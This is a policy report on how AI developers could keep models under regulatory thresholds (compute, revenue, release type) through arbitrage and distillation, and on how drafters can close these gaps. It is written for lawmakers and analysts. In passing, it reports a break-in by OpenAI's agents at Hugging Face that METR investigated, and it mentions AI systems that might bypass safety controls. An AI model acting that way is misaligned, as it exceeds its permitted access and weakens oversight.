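# How AI developers could structure model releases to avoid regulatory thresholds, and how rules can be drafted against it

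## Which rules have lines that a developer could stay under?

Several laws on advanced artificial intelligence apply only to models or companies above a stated size. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which developers must publish safety plans, assess risks and report accidents. The three American states add a test of the developer's annual revenue, and the EU excuses some freely licensed models from part of the paperwork. Developers have lighter duties or none for models that fall outside these lines. They can partly control where a model falls, because they choose how long to train it, which company trains it, what to publish, and when and where to release it.

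### Training compute and why lawmakers count it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Each adjustment requires arithmetic. A single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of these operations over the whole of training is the model's training compute. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a widely used chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

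Engineers can estimate the total before they start, from two numbers they have already chosen:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

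Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A single A100 running at its rated speed would need about 190,000 weeks to do this, and 19,000 of them would need ten weeks. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time. This model is well above the EU's upper line of 10^25 and well below the American line of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, its developer would have to cut the text to about 4 trillion tokens to get under the EU line, and could use up to about 42 trillion before crossing the American one.

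Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, so they use training compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler defend this by citing scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. Lower error tends to bring greater capability, and a more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it and has more people relying on it when it fails. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before it spends the money, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model was built. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms. Direct tests of dangerous capabilities would be a better guide to risk, but they are harder to run and come late. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a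 first filter to identify models that may deserve a closer look, and then use closer tests to decide which safeguards those models need.

They also judge training compute fairly hard to circumvent as a measure, because a developer that uses less of it to escape a rule gets a less capable model if the model architecture and training algorithm stay the same. But a developer that can change the method may get the same capability with less compute. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) lists several techniques that derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. It adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. It concludes that two models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

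People disagree about what the total should include. The formula covers pre-training, the long first run on general text. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at a task). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that refinement usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Downstream firms also refine models so often that re-measuring each time would be impractical. Those figures date from 2024, before developers began to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

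The California and New York laws instead count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A recital to the EU Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, also mentions the generation of synthetic data, or artificial training text. These differences can determine whether a developer near a threshold crosses it. Pre-training that uses 9 × 10^25 operations is under the American threshold, but a further 14% for refinement brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26, which is over it.

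Refinement also weakens the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A final stage that uses little compute can thus add as much capability as a far larger amount of initial training, yet the total rises only slightly, even under a rule that counts every operation in both stages.

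### The lines in force

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act's lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. In guidelines that do not bind the courts, the European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this tier if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset (about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula). Because the figure is only indicative, the tier may exclude a narrow model above it or include a versatile one below it.

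The Act itself sets the upper line at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this line matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. A provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the line as posing systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 comparison still gives 10^25 as the EU figure.

A relative line also applies to downstream modifiers, the firms that further train or alter someone else's model. Such a firm becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most models need for their entire training.

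American states set a higher threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model with the intention of using that much computation, which can be long before the model is finished. It becomes a large frontier developer, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a common owner with it.

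In March 2026, New York amended its own law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, to adopt these definitions almost word for word. The amendment dropped a floor of $100 million in compute cost and a clause on distilled models, both from an earlier version. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and it is the first of the three to require outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same two thresholds as in California and New York, and the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate in the same words.

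| Rule | Line | Main duties above it | In force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation; information for firms building on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content; EU representative for foreign providers | Since August 2025; older models by August 2027 | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Since August 2025; older models by August 2027 | European Commission |
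| California SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Short transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Since January 2026 | AGORA |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, and revenue above $500 million with affiliates | The duties above, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | Since January 2026 | AGORA |
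| New York RAISE Act | The same two lines as California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file an ownership disclosure and share the regulator's costs | From January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Close to New York's; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | From January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

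In the three states, crossing a line mainly requires a developer to write down its safety practices, publish them, follow them and report when something goes wrong. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No model on the market had reached it when Biden signed the order. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The Center also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. As more developers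 approach 10^26, more will also have a reason to ask whether they can avoid crossing it.

The figures may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions. More states may also adopt similar rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those converging on published safety frameworks.

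Congress has several proposals but has not agreed on a bill. The most developed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers as well as large ones. A small company with a very large model could therefore be exempt from even the basic duties that the state laws impose on it.

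Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that also used 10^26. The bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September 2026 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A week later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles without legislative text. They would reserve heightened review for systems with dangerous capabilities or a capacity for self-improvement that might bypass safety controls, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Such a trigger would give a developer no number to stay under, though somebody would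 still have to decide which tests count.

### Compute, company size and category

The lines in these laws measure different things, and a developer would need a different plan for each.

Compute thresholds apply to individual models. They include the two EU figures, the one-third rule for modifiers and the American threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer can take them into account when planning a training run, and even a company already under the heaviest duties can benefit from keeping a particular model below the threshold. For example, California requires a large developer's safety framework to cover its frontier models, but a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't count as a frontier model.

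California's $500 million threshold applies to a company's annual revenue, so the biggest developers, whose revenues are many times that, can't stay under it. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could stay under it while training a model above 10^26 operations, and California would then require only the short transparency report, incident reports and honest statements. The threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 counts as a large developer from January 2028. The EU's two compute tiers have no revenue test.

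Other lines depend on the type of release or who is making it. The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties under certain conditions, but only for models below the systemic-risk tier. EU duties begin when a model is placed on the market, which means it first becomes available there, whether by download, through a paid interface or inside another product. Internal uses also count if they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights. California and New York tie the transparency report to deployment, which means making the model available to a third party. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

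How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as where it sets them. In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying under either one. Each added condition exempts some firms the legislature did not want to burden, but it also gives other firms another way to avoid the duties. California's legislature recognized that its definitions left a gap, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.

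### Arbitrage, avoidance and evasion

Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully changing the form of an activity, but not its substance, to get lighter legal treatment. For an AI model, the substance is what the model can do and the harm that could follow. Avoidance is broader and covers any lawful step to stay outside a rule, including steps that change the substance. Evasion is unlawful and includes concealing a training run or reporting a false figure.

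Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Using a better algorithm to reach the same performance with 9 × 10^25 is ordinary efficiency if the company would have adopted it regardless of the law. Heim and Koessler attribute this to gradual technical progress and do not regard it as circumvention. Dropping the project and training a much smaller, weaker model to escape the duties is avoidance, and the public has little reason to object because the risk falls too. Dividing the same work among several companies so that none has to count the whole, and ending up with the same model, is arbitrage, provided the law permits them to count it that way.

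A company that stops training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under a 10^26 threshold, is hard to classify. It has changed the substance of its model a little. But capability rises smoothly with compute, so a model trained with a fifth less compute than planned will be nearly as good, while the full legal burden begins at the threshold. Whether to call this avoidance or arbitrage is largely a matter of taste.

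Efficiency differs from arbitrage in that the developer would have made the same choice had the threshold been set elsewhere, but outsiders seldom know whether that is true. Small models are cheaper to run, so there is nearly always a good commercial reason to make one, and a model just under a threshold is weak evidence of arbitrage by itself. The distinction still matters to whoever drafts the rule, because the remedies differ. Efficiency is a reason to revisit where the threshold is set, and Heim and Koessler note that it supports lowering the threshold over time, while cheaper computing, which brings smaller firms over it, supports raising it. Arbitrage calls for changing what counts toward the threshold, or whose activity is added together.

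How a developer might avoid a rule depends on the kind of line the rule draws. To stay under a compute line, a developer might use distillation, which trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, or divide a training project so that no single run or participant reaches the threshold. To stay under a revenue line, it might put the model in a company that has little revenue of its own. To qualify for the EU's open-source relief, it might release a model's weights (its trained parameters) with only as much other information as the relief requires. Where duties depend on release, it might present a new model as an update to an old one, keep the model for internal use, open it first to selected testers, or hold it back from one jurisdiction while selling it in the rest.

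## When does staying under a line pay?

Each of these moves exposes a developer to weaker models, lost sales, legal fees or the risk of a fine. A developer has a financial reason to make one only if the duties it avoids would cost more than the move itself. Published estimates put the cost of those duties at a small fraction of the cost of a large model, so a firm that would land just above a threshold has a real incentive to stay under it, but a firm far above it has almost none.

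### Notches and bunching

Economists call a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in cost a notch. Most income taxes avoid notches. Someone who earns one euro over a bracket's threshold pays the higher rate only on that euro, so nobody gains by earning less. The EU's compute threshold for systemic-risk duties is a notch. The developer of a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations normally has none of these duties, but at 1.01 × 10^25 it is presumed to have them all.

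Firms that would end up slightly above a notch have a reason to move below it, and no firm has a reason to move up. This usually produces bunching, an unusually large number of firms or products just on the favourable side, often with few just beyond it. Bunching is useful evidence because it can show up in ordinary data even when nobody admits to a motive, and economists have measured it among banks and cars. Detecting it takes many observations, though, and few models are near any of the AI thresholds yet.

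### Fleischer's account of regulatory arbitrage

*Regulatory Arbitrage*, an article by the legal scholar Victor Fleischer whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), sets out a general theory of how parties exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. They restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering" its economics. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, retells Fleischer's main example, in which a company incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although Delaware's corporate law would suit it better and make it cheapest to govern. The business is the same in either place. Fleischer considers the choice rational as long as the regulatory saving exceeds the added transaction costs.

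Arbitrage in financial markets tends to eliminate the price difference that makes it profitable, because traders push the two prices together by buying at the lower one and selling at the higher one. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage lacks this correction and that the difference in cost persists. Ten developers can stay under a compute threshold as easily as one, and the savings last until someone changes the rule.

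Fleischer named five constraints that keep firms from doing this all the time: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, the professional reputation of lawyers, ethics, and politics. He thought the professional and ethical constraints were close to trivial in practice. The EU Act has a counterpart to the legal constraint, since the Commission can designate models that fall below the compute line. The political constraint may weigh more on AI developers than on most firms, because developers expect to deal with the same lawmakers for years.

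Pollman adds two constraints that matter for technology companies, the first of which is bundling. A firm can rarely escape a single law without also losing customers, staff and investors it wants to keep. A developer can avoid the EU Act by staying out of the EU, but it then gives up the EU market.

Her other constraint is social licence, the public's willingness to let a business operate. Uber, the ride-hailing company, built much of its early growth on classifying its drivers as something other than employees. London refused to renew its operating licence in 2017, and Uber won a new one on appeal in 2018, for a shorter term than usual and with conditions. But the transport authority's stated grounds included software that Uber companies had used to evade regulators elsewhere, along with failures bearing on public safety. Lawful arbitrage alone might not have led to the refusal, which weakens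 the case as evidence for this constraint.

### The condition for a gain

With Fleischer's reasoning applied to an AI developer, restructuring pays when:

compliance cost saved > profit lost + cost of restructuring + (chance of a sanction × size of the sanction)

Staying under a line saves a company compliance costs only for the duties it avoids. A company that already sells one systemic-risk model has testers, lawyers and written procedures, so keeping a second model under the line saves only the work specific to that model. The saving also includes fines the company might have incurred for mistakes in carrying out the avoided duties.

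The lost profit is the revenue a firm forgoes by offering a weaker or less widely available model, minus any savings from shorter training. Restructuring also takes engineers' and lawyers' time and may delay the launch.

A firm that trains a smaller model breaks no rule and faces almost no risk of a sanction. The risk rises if the firm relies on a contestable reading of the law, for example by leaving synthetic data out of its compute total. The average penalty is the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size, but a cautious firm would treat that figure as too low.

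### What the duties cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most useful estimate for large models, putting the cost of compliance at just under €1 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP. About €480,000 of that is for five extra staff testing the model over four months, €138,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. At 10^26 FLOP the total is about €1.4 million. The two totals are 0.42% and 0.07% of the total investment The Future Society assumed for each model.

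The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules when it published these figures, and it estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that it considered the most burdensome proposal under consideration, not the final Act. Its percentages look small partly because the investment they are measured against includes buying the chips outright and paying a year's salaries. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a training run at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of euros. Compliance would cost about 3% as much as a €30 million run.

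Rinehart (2025), an opponent of regulation, reached a similar order of magnitude in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He asked several language models to read an earlier, stricter version of New York's bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. These figures rest on language models' guesses, and Rinehart himself takes their spread as a sign of how uncertain the costs are.

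*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher-sounding compliance costs for the EU Act, up to €400,000 for a system or model and as much as 17% of development costs. The two figures cannot both describe a frontier model, because 17% of its development costs would be tens of millions. A percentage drawn from small projects is a poor guide to frontier costs, because the paperwork for a model does not grow in proportion to its training budget. The paper argues that these costs give firms a reason to circumvent the Act, while its heavy penalties give them a reason to respect its letter, which makes lawful-looking avoidance more attractive than open breach.

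All these estimates leave out delay. Suppose a model would earn €300 million in its first year. If extra testing held up its launch by a month, the developer could lose €25 million, many times the cost of the testing. None of the four laws makes a developer wait for official approval of each model, so any delay depends on how quickly the developer can do its own work. Firms may also dislike revealing their methods, a drawback that is hard to value in money.

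Compliance is likely to get cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive ones, such as re-engineering a product, and expect some costs to remain after automation. Cheaper compliance reduces the first term of the condition, and so weakens the reason to stay under a line, at least where the duties are mostly writing and testing.

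### Fines and the chance of facing one

The EU's duties for model providers began in August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company merely for refusing a request for information. For a large developer, losing the European market could cost more than any fine.

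American penalties are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the 2026 amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's is 3%. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a federal bill that would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a breach lasting 100 days could cost $100 million.

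The size of a fine matters less if the regulator is unlikely to impose it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using these powers has 36 staff. The EU also appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). These staff and experts may be enough to examine the handful of companies that have notified the Office of a systemic-risk model. Finding a model that a provider should have notified but didn't is a different task, because a provider that believes it is under the line sends no notice, and the Office has to suspect something before it knows what to ask for. Itemised compute reports would make such models easier to find.

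California has fewer means of enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is more favorable to the design. It describes a law that trusts companies to choose and disclose their own safety practices while empowering public bodies to check their claims. But it too concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and it lists which companies the law should cover among the choices still to be made in implementing it.

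By early September 2026, California's legislature had passed SB 813, a bill that would have the state certify independent verifiers by January 2028. Independent checks can be expensive. The Next Web reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 in model credits, supplied free by OpenAI, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is nearly three times what The Future Society budgeted in 2023 for an outside evaluation at 10^25 FLOP, and two-fifths of California's maximum penalty for one violation.

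### Two firms near the EU line

Suppose Firm A, with annual turnover of €10 billion, plans to train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Firm B, with turnover of €200 million, plans one with 1.1 × 10^25, 10% above the threshold. Neither has another systemic-risk model, and each considers stopping at 9.9 × 10^24. Suppose also that training costs €30 million per 10^25 operations, which fits the Commission's "tens of millions".

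The example also needs a rule for how revenue depends on compute. Assume that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to what a model earns, and that each firm picked its planned size sensibly, so that the last euro of compute would earn back exactly one euro. If K is the planned compute bill and x is the share of the compute that the firm keeps, then:

profit lost = K × [ln(1/x) − (1 − x)]

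In the bracket, the logarithm gives the lost revenue, and the term subtracted from it gives the money saved on compute. Firm B keeps 90% of its compute, so its bracket is 0.105 − 0.100, or about 0.005. Firm A keeps 9.9%, so its bracket is 2.31 − 0.90, or 1.41.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | €1.4 million | €1.0 million | The Future Society, rounded |
| Revenue lost | €694 million | €3.5 million | Assumed revenue rule |
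| Compute cost saved | €270 million | €3.3 million | Assumed training cost |
| Profit lost | €424 million | €0.18 million | Revenue lost minus compute cost saved |
| Cost of restructuring | €0.2 million | €0.2 million | Assumption |
| Average cost of a sanction | €3 million | €0.15 million | Assumed 1% chance of the maximum fine |
| Result of staying under | Loses about €425 million | Gains about €0.5 million | |

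Firm B gains because the compute it gives up was worth barely more than its price, and it avoids the entire compliance cost. On these assumptions, any similar firm planning to use up to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations would also gain, so the firms that bunch under the line would come from that range. The range widens if compute is cheaper. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate in the high tens of millions of dollars for a run at California's threshold of 10^26, which implies roughly €8 million per 10^25. At that price, the range would extend to 1.4 × 10^25. If compute stayed at the original price but the duties cost ten times as much as The Future Society estimated, it would extend to 1.9 × 10^25. Firm A is far outside the range in every case.

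The risk of a fine makes compliance more attractive. If Firm B thought the chance of the maximum fine was more than about 4%, it would do better to comply. Firm A could accept less risk, because the maximum fine grows with turnover and the compliance cost hardly does. Even if Firm A could stay under the line without losing any capability or sales, doing so would pay only if the chance of a €300 million fine were below about 0.4%. In California, where Firm A would risk $1 million per violation, fines would barely affect the decision.

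The revenue rule is the weakest part of the example. Many customers may switch to whichever model is slightly better, so a 10% cut in compute could cost Firm B far more than €0.18 million. A company may also want to stay under the line for reasons that estimates of compliance cost don't capture, such as secrecy or a launch date.

### Do compute thresholds invite avoidance?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued in April 2024 that compute is a peculiarly bad basis for regulation. His essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts compute with the size of a bank. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, puts heavier rules on larger banks, which causes problems of its own, but firms generally want to grow. Compute is a cost that firms want to cut even without a law, so a threshold strengthens an existing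 incentive to use less compute, which undermines the threshold.

He sees this pressure across the industry. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies facing American export controls have to economise, and for the largest firms even a tiny gain in efficiency can be worth millions of dollars. His example is an openly released Cohere model that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. If lawmakers raise the threshold as the frontier advances, smaller firms soon reach the old level of capability without any duties, but if they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry.

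Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published later in 2024, replies that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, and that the leading companies are betting on still more. New dangers should therefore appear first in models well above the line. The article adds that the obvious alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would most heavily burden the start-ups that critics of thresholds want to protect. It also argues that a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it.

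Ball concedes that frontier developers aim for massive scale, which limits his argument. Firms want to cut their cost per unit, but they can spend the saving on a larger or better model, and a leading developer usually has reason to. Firm A would use a better algorithm to get more out of its 10^26 operations. The contrast with banks is also weaker than he suggests, since any firm that has chosen its size well loses little by being slightly smaller, whether size is measured in operations or assets.

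His argument is stronger for developers behind the frontier, which can match last year's best models with less compute and may have no commercial need to cross the line. Transformer's reply doesn't cover these developers, because it addresses the first appearance of a dangerous capability and expressly sets aside whether thresholds should fall as better algorithms give smaller models the same capability.

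## Can distillation keep a capable model below the compute threshold?

Distillation gives a small model much of a large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Firms behind the frontier use it to catch up, and leading developers use it to make cheap versions of their own best models. Most of the computation behind the small model takes place in a different training run, which the laws in force largely do not count. Distillation can therefore keep a capable model under a threshold, though probably by less than the most quoted figure suggests. An EU rule on synthetic data partly closes this gap for some methods.

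### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict each next token in real text. After the words "the capital of Australia is", the text gives a single right answer, "Canberra". A teacher model instead gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and a little for "Melbourne". A student model that learns to reproduce these probabilities also learns which wrong answers are more plausible, so it learns more from each token than it would from the text alone. The teacher computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits.

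A developer that can reach the teacher only through a paid interface usually can't see the teacher's logits, but it can still have the teacher write answers and train the student on the text. Many engineers call this distillation too, but Epoch AI reserves the word for training on logits and treats text written by a model as synthetic data. The distinction matters for the EU's compute count.

Three amounts of compute stand behind the student: the teacher's training, the teacher's work in producing its outputs, and the student's own training. Producing outputs takes only the prediction step, which accounts for two of the six operations in the training formula, so:

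teacher's outputs = 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

student's training = 6 × student parameters × tokens

If the teacher has 15 times as many parameters as the student, producing its probabilities for a text takes five times as much compute as training the student on that text. Training the teacher will often have taken even more. Epoch AI observes that policies typically count only the student's training run. It gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

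### A teacher that never goes on sale

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could use this. It trains a teacher above the threshold and never puts it on the market. They call this teacher "Incognito". The developer then distils it into a student that sits below the threshold, and sells the student. In EU terms, the teacher might take 5 × 10^25 operations and the student 4 × 10^24, which is 60% under the line for systemic-risk duties. They add that the plan depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for models that a company keeps to itself. (Whether an unreleased teacher has duties of its own depends on each law's rules about release and internal use.)

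They also consider a developer who uses a teacher below the compute threshold to train a better model that also stays below it. This is less convincing for distillation, because a distilled student normally performs somewhat worse than its teacher. They rely here on two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent gives demonstrations to a new agent, which may eventually outperform it. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to train a new one quickly.

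Nobody would build an Incognito teacher just to save on compliance. At €30 million per 10^25 operations, the price assumed earlier for the two firms near the EU line, a teacher of 5 × 10^25 costs €150 million, while the duties on the student would cost about €1 million. The plan makes sense for a company that wants the teacher anyway but has its own reasons not to sell it. The teacher may be too expensive to run for customers, or worth more as a source of training data. Such a company gets lighter treatment for the student at no extra cost, as a by-product of ordinary engineering.

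### How large is the saving?

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume distillation and similar techniques can reduce compute by a factor of up to about ten. Their evidence comes from older and mostly small models. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT. MiniMA, which learned from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, used 50 times less compute.

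All three figures compare a student with its teacher. They show how much smaller a student can be, but not how much compute distillation saves, because the student may also be worse. Judging what a threshold misses requires comparing the student with an equally good model trained without a teacher. The paper has one such comparison for language models, drawn from experiments published in 2023, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

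The reinforcement-learning results do compare agents with equal performance, and the reductions in training are larger. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, but only two to five times less to beat it. These agents were learning particular tasks, though, so the reductions may not carry over to general-purpose language models.

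The choice of figure makes a big difference to a regulator. A student trained with 9 × 10^24 operations falls just under the EU threshold. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, that student is about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 operations, which is moderately above the threshold. If the factor is ten, it matches an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^25, close to the American threshold.

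More recent work suggests the saving has limits. Apple researchers led by Dan Busbridge reported in 2025, from experiments with models of up to about 12 billion parameters, that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. They also found that distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have many students, but that a developer who must train a teacher for just one student would generally do better to use all the compute for ordinary training. Their models were far smaller than anything near a legal threshold, so the saving at 10^25 operations is an extrapolation, and I would not base a rule on the factor of ten.

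### Llama 4 and its teacher

Meta's Llama 4 family, announced in April 2025, is the clearest public case of a teacher model above the EU compute threshold with students below it. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled the two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, from the much larger Behemoth. Meta published enough about all three to roughly estimate their training compute with the usual formula, which counts only the parameters active for each token.

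| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | 288 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 520% |
| Scout | 17 billion | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% |
| Maverick | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |

Behemoth's figure is the least certain. Meta said the overall training mix for the family contained more than 30 trillion tokens, and the estimate assumes that Behemoth trained on about that many. When Meta announced the models, it was still training Behemoth and offered only the two smaller ones for download.

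No evidence shows that Meta arranged this to avoid the EU's rules. Meta publicly promoted the teacher model, and in 2024 it had released Llama 3.1 405B, which it reported took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. It also had the usual commercial reasons for making small models.

Counting the computation behind the teacher's outputs can also greatly increase a student's total. Producing probabilities for all of Maverick's 22 trillion training tokens would take Behemoth 2 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly six times the compute used in Maverick's own training, and would put Maverick over the EU threshold if it counts. Meta avoided most of this extra computation by training the two models together, a method known as codistillation. Behemoth had to make predictions for its own training anyway, and Maverick learned from the same predictions. A lawyer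 might still have to decide whether those operations belong to the teacher's training or the student's.

### DeepSeek's six million dollars

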